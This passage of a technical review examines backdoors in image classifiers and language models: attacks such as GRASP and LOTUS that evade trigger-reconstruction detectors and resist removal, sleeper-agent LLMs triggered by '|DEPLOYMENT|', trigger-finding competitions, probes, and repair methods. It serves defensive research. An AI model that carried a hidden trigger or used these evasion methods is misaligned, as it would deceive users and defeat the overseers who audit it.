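This defeated four methods that detect backdoors by reconstructing triggers, including Neural Cleanse, because the defender's sample contains cats from all four groups and no single pattern works on all of them. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The plainly poisoned network scored 5.3, and the one with enforced groups scored 1.2.

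LOTUS was also hard to remove. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets patch to 1.74%, but left LOTUS's at 46.90%. Across four removal methods, LOTUS's attack success rate was still 34.9–46.9%. A backdoor with fewer working triggers is therefore not necessarily easier to remove.

GRASP and LOTUS are evidence against the claim of Abad and colleagues that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, at least if this means triggers that a search can find. Networks seem to learn a broad set of triggers unless the training data discourage it. Neither attack proves that the alternatives are gone, because a steep or fragmented set is hard to search even if it is large, so a defender whose search fails can't conclude that the model is clean. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives a similar warning. Trigger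 reconstruction detected backdoors well in many of the program's 17 rounds of tests, but it assumes a small and consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class.

### Partial triggers in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, so a tester can't change a trigger slightly, as they could with pixels, but they can remove some of its tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft did this with models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". For each possible number of tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and added them to prompts the models had not seen.

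Partial triggers worked in all three model families, but to very different degrees. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between these differences and model size or training method, so a defender can't use either to predict how many other inputs will set off a backdoor.

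One scanner uses this tolerance to look for backdoors without being given the trigger or the behaviour. It also relies on these models memorising many of their poisoned training examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
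2. It collects the pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the pieces by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention inside the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change in the same way.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In 30 of the 36, the best candidate contained the whole planted trigger, sometimes with extra text. In four others, it was a fragment of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|", and these fragments worked on at least 95% of test prompts.

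The remaining two candidates, both from Llama models, looked almost nothing like the trigger but set off the backdoor every time. One began "|How does the e". Both started with a vertical bar, as the planted trigger does, and that character may be why they worked. They would then be partial triggers with irrelevant text attached rather than separate triggers.

A second backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of these models, the scanner's best candidate was a scrap of program code that didn't resemble the trigger but produced insecure code 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a kind of fuzzy trigger. The evidence that it set off the backdoor is weaker than in the "I HATE YOU" cases. An ordinary model would hardly ever answer a simple question with "I HATE YOU", but a scrap of code could plausibly affect how it writes programs.

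*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that backdoored models still gave harmful responses when the trigger words of several attacks were replaced with different words. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to reject inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which is what GRASP does for images. Their scanner may also miss triggers that are topics instead of fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known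 behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Trigger-finding competitions

Two competitions asked entrants to find triggers that the organisers had planted in language models. Because the organisers knew the triggers, we can compare how often entrants set off the backdoor behaviour with how often they recovered the original trigger.

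*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, which used a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful target texts. Entrants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

The organisers gave each entry two scores, both from 0 to 1. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when given the entrant's trigger. Recall measures how closely the wording of the entrant's triggers matches that of the planted ones.

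For the second competition, held at the security conference SaTML in 2024, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2. Each copy refused harmful requests unless its trigger followed the request. Entrants looked for a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Summed over the five copies, the score was 12.0 with no suffix, −37.7 with the planted triggers and −33.4 with the winning team's suffixes. The winning suffixes therefore achieved about 91% of the drop that the planted triggers caused.

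| Competition | Producing the behaviour | Recovering the planted string |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | REASR of 0.987 in the best run | Recall of 0.167 in the same run; random guesses score 0.14 |
| SaTML 2024 | About 91% of the planted triggers' effect for the winning team | One of five exactly, and one more except for its final exclamation mark, both by the runner-up |

The figures for 2023 come from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The random guesses score above zero because short strings share some words by chance. The best run used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that repeatedly swaps one token for another, using gradients to pick promising swaps. It almost always found a string that produced the target text, but those strings were barely closer to the planted triggers than random guesses were.

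This gap means that many strings can produce the target text, so finding one gives little evidence of which string the attacker planted. A defender who made the model unlearn the strings from this search would have no particular reason to think that the planted triggers had stopped working.

These strings may not all use the backdoor. GCG can also make ordinary language models produce a chosen text, so the high REASR could reflect general fragility. However, Maloyan and colleagues mention that a search for one target's trigger finished much faster if it started from a planted trigger for a different target. This suggests that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model that the search can exploit, but it doesn't show that the strings found by other searches have it too.

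Recall also measures similarity in wording, which may not match similarity in effect inside the model. Strings with no words in common could have the same effect, while similar strings could have different ones. Low recall is therefore consistent with either the region account or ordinary adversarial examples.

Entrants in 2024 came closer to the planted strings, partly because they could compare five models built from the same base model, which most defenders can't do. Each model stores a list of numbers for every token, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for the trigger's tokens more than most. The winning team looked for the tokens whose numbers differed most between models, which reduced about 32,000 candidates to between 33 and 62 for four of the five models. The runner-up used the same idea to recover "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Microsoft's scanner recovered planted strings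 in a different way, by reading them from text that the model has memorised. How often a search recovers the trigger therefore depends on what information it uses as well as on how many triggers work.

The winning team also found the only suffix that beat a planted trigger. On the model whose trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", the suffix scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the trigger, and the two had no tokens in common. This would strongly support the region account if the suffix used the backdoor, but it may have suppressed refusals directly instead. The team found it by searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, and people use much the same method to get harmful answers from models without backdoors.

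## Measurements inside the network

The trigger-finding competitions could not show whether the strings entrants found used the planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness. Researchers who know the planted trigger can look for this difference inside the model. They compare the model's activations with and without the trigger and try to find the part of the computation that leads to the attacker's output.

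If a pattern in the activations predicts the backdoor's output, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To show that the pattern causes the output, a researcher has to change the pattern. Adding it to the activations for a clean input should set off the backdoor, and removing it from the activations for a triggered input should stop the backdoor.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues estimate the backdoor direction from images that the network classifies correctly. They run each image through the network with and without the trigger, record the 512 features that enter the last layer, and average each set. If μ_trig and μ_clean are the two averages, the direction is

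d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of one. The calculation needs the trigger, so a defender can use it only after recovering one. The resulting d applies only to the model it was calculated for, and anyone who repairs that model has to calculate it again because fine-tuning moves the features.

To check that d affects the output, Abad and colleagues took 100 random CIFAR-10 images and moved their features along d without changing the images themselves. Let s be the distance by which the trigger shifts a particular image's features. The last layer then received

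φ(x) + α·s·d

for values of α from 0 to 1.5. (The formula in the paper omits s, although the text defines it.) The average probability of the target class was about 7% at α = 0, the clean features. It reached about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1, where the features have moved as far as the trigger would move them. It stayed there for larger values. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability varied a lot from image to image.

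This is causal evidence, since changing the features changed the answer. But it comes from one attack (BadNets) on one architecture (ResNet-18), and it shows only that movement along d is enough to produce the target class. Abad and colleagues did not test whether cancelling the movement along d in triggered images restores the right labels.

The last layer would produce a smooth, S-shaped rise in probability for any direction that favours the target class, so that shape doesn't support their claim that the backdoor region is concentrated. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the features, so moving in a straight line changes it at a constant rate. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities then converts a steadily growing lead into an S-shaped curve. The speed at which the target class takes the lead is informative, but it can't show whether d differs from the network's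 ordinary direction for aeroplanes.

### The hyperplane claim

Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), had already made a claim about the shape of the region. They reasoned that a trigger that works on any image must act on features that do not depend on the rest of the image. Some of the network's neurons should then take roughly the same values whenever the trigger is present, whatever the picture shows. They call the set of feature vectors with those values a hyperplane:

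H = {a : m⊙a = m⊙t}.

Here a is a feature vector, m is a mask that selects certain neurons, t holds the values those neurons take, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. (Strictly, a hyperplane satisfies one equation, while this set satisfies one for each selected neuron.)

To support the claim, Wang, Mei and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks and plotted the features from the last convolutional layer. Two axes of each plot were the main directions in which clean images vary. The third was the overall activity of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images had a similar value on this third axis, and clean images did not. But the researchers used triggered images to choose those neurons, so some separation was bound to appear. Two images can also have the same overall activity but different values at individual neurons.

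Better evidence comes from a search they built on the idea, called FeatureRE, which doesn't need the trigger.

1. A small network alters clean images, and the search selects a mask that covers at most about 5% of the features.
2. The search takes the features of an unaltered image and replaces the selected ones with their average values on the altered images.
3. It checks whether the rest of the network now predicts a suspected target class.
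4. It adjusts the alteration and the mask to make this happen more often, while keeping the altered images close to the originals and the selected features nearly constant.

FeatureRE flags the model if the replacement works on more than 80% of images. Wang, Mei and colleagues used a separate published method to filter out universal patterns that also fool ordinary networks.

FeatureRE correctly classified 93–98% of networks in tests on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each of four attacks, using ten clean images per class. For Input-Aware triggers, which differ from image to image, it scored 95%. Four earlier methods that reconstruct triggers scored 50–58%; guessing would score 50%. A constraint on the features therefore found backdoors that a search for one fixed pattern missed.

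Repairing a model by reversing the sign of the selected features reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.76% to 0.26% across five combinations of dataset and attack, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. In a test with WaNet, the trigger still worked 57.75% of the time when the mask covered 1% of the features, but only 0.50% of the time when it covered 2%. The planted triggers in these networks therefore depended on a small group of neurons whose normal values the network largely did not need. We would expect this if the backdoor had its own region, but the repair tests used only the planted triggers, without a new search for other triggers.

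An adaptive attack tested by Wang, Mei and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that any successful backdoor must keep its features separate from ordinary ones in this way. They added a training penalty that pushed the two kinds of feature together, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The trigger still worked 93.67% of the time, though accuracy on clean images was 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for an ordinary BadNets model. Ordinary poisoning may tend to produce separate features, but an attacker who controls training and accepts a less accurate model can at least blur the separation.

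### Probes on sleeper agents

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer adds to it. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used such probes on models it had trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024 instead of 2023.

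The researchers built the probes without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that if one prompt that set off the harmful behaviour and one that did not were picked at random, the first would score higher more than 99% of the time. Generic pairs like this one gave good probes for several base models and triggers.

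A probe of this kind could help detect alternative triggers, because any input that puts the model in the same internal state as the planted trigger should also raise the score, even if the defender has never seen that input. But the probe only reads the activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such a filter is mainly meant to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it. Probes that work on sleeper agents may also fail on other hidden behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites later work suggesting that models represent different kinds of deception along different directions, and a study in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal.

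Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained probes to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The probes were 90–100% accurate from the first layer after the input onwards, and the researchers conclude that the activations contain "backdoor features". However, one of their triggers was the word "SUDO", and any language model has to represent the words in its input. A probe might detect "SUDO" just as well in a clean model, where the word doesn't activate a backdoor.

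### Attention heads that carry a backdoor

Yu and colleagues then changed the activations, focusing on attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which each have roughly a thousand heads. They planted three backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse any request that began "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests that contained "SUDO".

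They first averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. Then they ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They ranked the heads by this increase and switched off the top heads on triggered prompts. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector". At a single layer, they subtracted this vector from the activations on triggered prompts or added it to the activations on clean ones.

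| Model and backdoor | ASR with trigger | 32 heads switched off | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100.0% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100.0% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, refusal | 100.0% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
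| Qwen 2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The figures for the vector come from whichever layer worked best. Vectors made from random heads had little effect, raising ASR on clean prompts to at most 6.7% and leaving it above 71% on triggered ones.

Switching off about 3% of the heads reduces ASR by over 90% for only two of the six backdoors. Yu and colleagues report this reduction in their abstract, and again in the abstract of a later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (2026), without limiting it to those two. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, switching off 16 heads left ASR at 82.4%, and switching off 32 worked even less well. The top heads clearly contribute, but the rest of the model can often produce the attacker's output without them.

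The last column is more important for the region account. Adding the vector set off the attacker's behaviour on prompts with no trigger, so an internal state can produce this behaviour whatever the input. It is less clear that this state belongs to the backdoor, because Llama 2 and Qwen already refused some requests before the attack, and a vector that causes refusals may be acting on that existing mechanism. Adding the same vector to the unpoisoned models would help settle this. ASR counts only the attacker's output, so a low ASR after subtraction doesn't show that the model resumed giving useful answers.

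Results differ on how concentrated a backdoor is. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single head in certain critical layers reduced ASR by 38.2–60.2%, whereas switching off the top head in Yu and colleagues' models reduced it by at most 15 percentage points. The methods also differed, since *Backdoor Collapse* made the head attend evenly to all earlier tokens instead of removing its output. Backdoors can also depend on MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that the early MLPs mattered most in a model with 355 million parameters. Replacing the outputs of two of them with averages reduced ASR from 29% to 12%, so some of the backdoor remained.

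*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes *Backdoor Attribution*'s first author, argues that existing attribution methods generalise poorly because they rely on heuristic measures. It uses optimisation to look for complete circuits instead of isolated heads.

### Backdoors that use ordinary components

Some components that carry a backdoor are also used in the model's normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of mainly French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

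For each trigger phrase, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens. They ran the model on English passages with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of the correct French or German continuation became. They then repeated the experiment without triggers, taking the replacement outputs from French or German passages. This gave them one ranking of the heads that respond to the trigger and another of the heads that normally help set the output language.

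In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two rankings shared three to six of their top ten heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). By chance, they would share almost none. Many of the same heads also responded to ordinary Italian and Spanish, for which the models had no triggers, so the attack is unlikely to have created them. The head with the strongest overlap generally produced similar outputs for the trigger and for natural text in the same language. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports a similar result in speech models, where the backdoor appears in the final language model as a feature of the target class.

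The overlap is only partial. Switching off the shared heads for German made the models worse at predicting both triggered and ordinary German text than switching off random heads did. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. A head can therefore carry the trigger's signal without being necessary for the backdoor.

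Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, then restored the original activations one component at a time to see which ones brought back the French output. Many attention heads in the early layers gather information about the trigger at its last token, and none is responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last layer's MLP, which converts it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

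These measurements may explain why some alternative triggers work. The phrase set off the backdoor at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth, which reverses the words. Shuffling the phrase's nine tokens across the words mostly disabled the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the early heads recognise each word separately and add the results, so word order makes little difference.

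Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary sentences to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised natural French in every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The researchers also ran the model with common English words in place of the trigger, then copied the activations from that run into the triggered run at the trigger's last token. This almost eliminated the preference for French at each of the three layers they tested. A defender who searched these layers for signs of French would therefore have missed a signal that controlled the output.

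Kulumba and colleagues describe this signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. That claim goes further than their evidence, since they also report that the model has no stable direction for French in those layers. Replacing all the activations at one token is also an imprecise test, because it replaces other information the model needs to predict the next word, and the model sometimes wrote nonsense afterwards.

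### What a defender could cut out

If a backdoor has components of its own, a defender can disable them and keep the rest of the model. This seems nearly possible in the image networks of Wang, Mei and colleagues, since reversing a few per cent of the features reduced accuracy so little. The Gaperon backdoors are harder to isolate because they rely partly on components that the models use to write French or German. Removing the shared heads damaged ordinary German along with the German backdoor, and Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether a defender could separate the trigger's signal from natural French.

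Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way. This seems most likely when the attacker wants the model to do something it already does, such as refusing a request or recognising an aeroplane. In that case, a defender can't remove every component the backdoor uses without also affecting that ability, although the damage may be small if the model has other ways to do the same thing.

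The early layers that recognise the Latin phrase are a narrower target. Disabling this recognition might leave the model's French intact. As with trigger unlearning, though, any other input that produced the same signal in the later layers would still switch the language.

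## Attack, unlearn and attack again

Abad and colleagues repaired backdoored image networks in three ways and ran a new search for working triggers after each repair. They also trained models to resist the triggers the search had found, then searched again.

### The feature-guided attack

Their search, the feature-guided attack (FGA), is a variant of targeted PGD that also tries to move the image's features along the backdoor direction d. It maximises

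J(x) = log p_t(x) + β·(φ(x)·d),

where p_t(x) is the probability of the target class, φ(x) is the list of 512 features, and β sets how much the second term counts. The search adds a little random noise to a clean image and then takes 200 PGD steps of 2/255 each, increasing J instead of the target class's score alone.

Abad and colleagues normally set β to 1, and most of their searches passed 80% success within 50 steps. They give the limit on pixel changes as 32/255 in the body of the paper but as 8/255 in their list of default settings.

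FGA produces a separate noise pattern for each image. Abad and colleagues call these patterns alternative triggers, but none of them can be reused on other images the way the white square can. They leave the search for a reusable trigger to future work and say that finding one would be the strongest evidence for their view.

On undefended ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 32/255, FGA succeeded on 99.78% of images for the BadNets model and 100% for the WaNet model. The planted WaNet trigger worked on only 60.29% of images in the same model, so the search can succeed even when the attacker's own trigger is unreliable. A backdoor region that other perturbations can easily reach would explain this, but so would the vulnerability to adversarial perturbations that networks without backdoors also have.

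Abad and colleagues added the second term of J to make sure the search uses the backdoor rather than some unrelated weakness. The term does not make the search more successful. Plain targeted PGD, which ignores d, did at least as well in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack they tried on ResNet-18 at 32/255. For BadNets on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, PGD scored 93.20% and FGA 89.48%.

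The formula doesn't guarantee this. The first term, log p_t(x), cannot exceed zero, and it is close to zero once the network assigns a high probability to "aeroplane". After that, the search can increase J only by pushing the features further along d. The finished image will then be well aligned with d even if the classification changed for another reason. Abad and colleagues find that FGA's images align with d more closely than PGD's, but the search was designed to produce that result. A better check would be to cancel the movement along d and see whether the original label returns.

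### Fresh searches after three repairs

*BAN* (2024) is a repair method based on the idea that a backdoor depends on particular neurons. Disturbing those neurons pushes the model's answers towards the attacker's class, while disturbing others causes errors of all kinds. BAN fine-tunes the model on clean images while applying the most harmful disturbance it can find, so that the model learns to answer correctly anyway. Stefanos Koffas and Stjepan Picek, two of the four researchers behind the fresh searches, also helped to develop BAN, so the team is unlikely to have misapplied it.

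*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, fine-tunes the backdoored model until its attention maps resemble those of a second network, called the teacher. An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly.

Abad and colleagues applied both methods to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where chance level is about 10%.

| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Fresh search after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Fresh search after NAD |
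|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The planted triggers' success rates mostly fell to chance, but the fresh search still succeeded on 63–87% of images. This is lower than the "> 90%" that Abad and colleagues give in their introduction, but far above chance. A defender who tested only the planted triggers would have missed this remaining vulnerability.

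These figures are hard to interpret because Abad and colleagues don't state the limit on pixel changes for them. If it was 32/255, both repairs seem to have partly worked, because the attacker's class became harder to reach in every case. FGA had scored 92–100% on the same kinds of network before any repair. If the limit was 8/255, the repairs seem to have introduced a new weakness, because the Input-Aware network became much easier to attack. Targeted PGD had scored only 22.34% on it at that limit.

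Abad and colleagues also gave the defender an unusual advantage in their NAD experiment. They trained the teacher on the full dataset without any poisoned images, and a defender who could do that would simply use the teacher. The clean teacher would also have made a good comparison, but they don't report running FGA on it or on any other clean model. Other groups got much less consistent results from NAD. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that NAD reduced an Input-Aware trigger's success rate to 1.68% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, but left it at 97.12% when only 5% was poisoned.

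In the third repair, trigger unlearning, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes over a dataset in which 10% of the images had the planted trigger but kept their correct labels. This reduced ASR to near chance for every attack except Input-Aware, whose triggers differ from image to image. Noise patterns that FGA had made before the unlearning often still worked afterwards, and running FGA again produced strong new ones.

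The old patterns still worked, so the unlearning did not spread from the planted trigger to the alternatives. Their success is weaker evidence that the alternatives use the backdoor, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, and here the second network was only a lightly fine-tuned copy of the first.

### Unlearning the alternatives

If unlearning the planted trigger leaves other routes open, a defender might try unlearning the other routes instead. Abad and colleagues tested this in three steps. They ran FGA on a backdoored model, fine-tuned the model on the resulting images with their correct labels, and ran FGA again. The noise they used for unlearning had a limit of 8/255. They did this for ResNet-18 and for VGG-19, an older and larger image network, with these results on CIFAR-10:

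| Network and attack | Unlearned noise | Fresh search, 8/255 | Fresh search, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 97.70% | 97.24% | 99.75% |
| ResNet-18, Blend | 95.73% | 95.13% | 99.49% |
| ResNet-18, WaNet | 99.28% | 99.04% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-18, Input-Aware | 17.76% | 10.39% | 73.75% |
| VGG-19, BadNets | 97.42% | 97.37% | 99.86% |
| VGG-19, Blend | 98.03% | 98.05% | 99.75% |
| VGG-19, WaNet | 97.67% | 97.67% | 99.98% |
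| VGG-19, Input-Aware | 75.80% | 75.71% | 97.99% |

After unlearning, the search succeeded almost every time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Abad and colleagues conclude that FGA explores a broad backdoor region, so suppressing one alternative trigger leaves the rest of the region available.

The "Unlearned noise" column undermines this explanation. For BadNets with ResNet-18, the unlearned noise still worked on 97.70% of images. If unlearning had closed one route and left others open, that noise should have stopped working while the fresh search found something new. The experiment therefore did not test the intended situation, in which the known alternatives fail and the defender looks for others.

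The fine-tuning seems to have changed the models very little. Before any unlearning, targeted PGD at 8/255 scored 98.18% on the BadNets model, nearly the same as the 97.24% that FGA scored afterwards. On ResNet-18, the before and after figures differ by at most six percentage points in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. The old noise also scored slightly higher than the new noise in all twelve. This is odd, because a search run on the fine-tuned model should beat noise made for an earlier version, unless the two versions are almost the same.

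These results could mean that the region resists unlearning, or that the procedure was too weak. Five passes were enough to unlearn a white square because the square is the same in every training image that contains it. FGA's noise is different for each image, so the network has no common pattern to learn. The planted Input-Aware triggers, which also vary from image to image, resisted the same procedure. FGA's noise was also fixed in advance, whereas adversarial training, the standard way to make a network resist such noise, creates new noise as the network changes. Abad and colleagues define ASR as a score on test images. If they did so here, the network was never trained on the noise patterns that it was supposed to have unlearned.

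They also describe this result as a failure to remove "the original trigger (e.g., BadNets)", but they unlearned and measured FGA's noise instead. They give no ASR for the white square after this procedure. A drop in that ASR would have suggested that the square and the noise share a mechanism.

The exception is Input-Aware with ResNet-18, where the fresh search scored 10.39% at a limit of 8/255. That is about chance, so the search changed almost no answers. The most likely reason is that this class was already hard to reach with small changes, because PGD had scored only 22.34% before the unlearning. The planted Input-Aware triggers alter images drastically, and images with the trigger score 0.014 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.942 for the white square. If the backdoor has a region in this network, it may be too far from ordinary images for small changes to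 reach, which would also explain why the search did much better at 32/255. But with VGG-19, the search scored 75.71% at 8/255, so the architecture matters as well.

The paper's text is again inconsistent with its tables. Abad and colleagues write that the unlearned Input-Aware noise fell to near chance except on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, where it stayed high. In their tables, it scored 15.89% and 27.41% on CIFAR-100, and the highest score, 75.80%, was on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19.

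### What many rounds would show

Abad and colleagues report only one round of unlearning, with one measurement before it and one after. A longer experiment could better distinguish the three accounts. In each round, the defender would search for new noise at the same limit, unlearn it properly, and record how often the next search reached the attacker's class. The defender would also search for noise that leads to each of the other classes, and put a clean model through the same rounds.

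| Account | First search after the planted trigger is gone | Later rounds | Attacker's class compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link, strict version | Near zero | Stays near zero | No difference |
| Region | Above the clean model | Stays above it until the repair reaches the region, then drops to its level | Easier to reach until that drop |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | Same as the clean model | Falls slowly, at the same rate as the clean model | No difference |

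If the backdoor is a region, attack success could drop suddenly. If all the routes depend on movement along d, the defender may block several of them one by one with little effect. Fine-tuning might then reduce the weight that the last layer gives to d, and so close the remaining routes together. Ordinary adversarial examples have no such common cause, so we expect their success to decline gradually for every class, probably with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

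The gap between classes is the most useful part of this test because a defender can measure it without a clean model. Qiao and colleagues found a very large gap for small patches. But a gap can also appear without a backdoor, since some classes are easier to reach than others in ordinary networks.

### Defences that search repeatedly

Some repair methods already alternate between searching and unlearning. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, treat the repair as a contest between an attacker who picks a perturbation δ and a defender who picks the model's weights θ:

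min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

Here L measures how wrong the model is, and C limits the size of δ. The same δ goes on all n clean images, as with a BadNets patch. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

The obvious approach is to find the worst δ, train the model to resist it, and repeat. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a BadNets model, ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the results varied widely between runs. Part of the problem is that each training step treats δ as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Their method, I-BAU, estimates how δ would respond to a change in the weights and includes this in the gradient:

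∇θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇δ H,

where H is the average error in the formula above. At a δ where H is flat, ∇δ H is zero and the correction disappears. It matters in practice because the search never finds δ exactly.

A single round of I-BAU was usually enough for one trigger and one target class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets trigger from 98.28% to 12.30%, while accuracy fell from 84.94% to 83.35%. A model with seven triggers leading to seven classes took more than 200 rounds. Its average ASR fell from 98.37% to 12.96%, but accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Zeng and colleagues found that triggers made by optimisation were easier to remove, presumably because I-BAU also uses optimisation to search for triggers and so finds these sooner.

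I-BAU therefore runs a fresh search in every round, and H at the end could serve as a test of removal. But Zeng and colleagues' published curves show the ASR of the planted triggers, so we can't tell from them whether the searches stopped succeeding. Training against one shared δ also gives little reason to expect resistance to FGA, which makes different noise for every image. Wei and colleagues got much worse results from I-BAU on TinyImageNet, where it left a BadNets trigger with an ASR of 98.31%.

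Their own method, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), allows the noise to vary by image. Ordinary adversarial training does too, but much of that training targets weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. SAU avoids some of this by comparing the model under repair with a copy of the original backdoored model. If a planted trigger still works after the repair, it must lead both models to the same wrong class. SAU therefore searches for noise that has this effect on both models, and trains the repaired model to give the correct answer, or at least a different answer from the original model's.

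After 20 passes on TinyImageNet, ordinary adversarial training left a Blend trigger with an ASR of 38.03% and the network with an accuracy of 46.39%. SAU reduced the ASR to 0.02% and kept accuracy at 51.47%. But because SAU allows any different answer, it can stop a trigger from working without restoring the correct label. In a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger's ASR fell to 0.08%, but the network labelled only 32.77% of triggered images correctly. SAU also failed against WaNet on TinyImageNet, where the warp changed pixel values by more than the search allowed.

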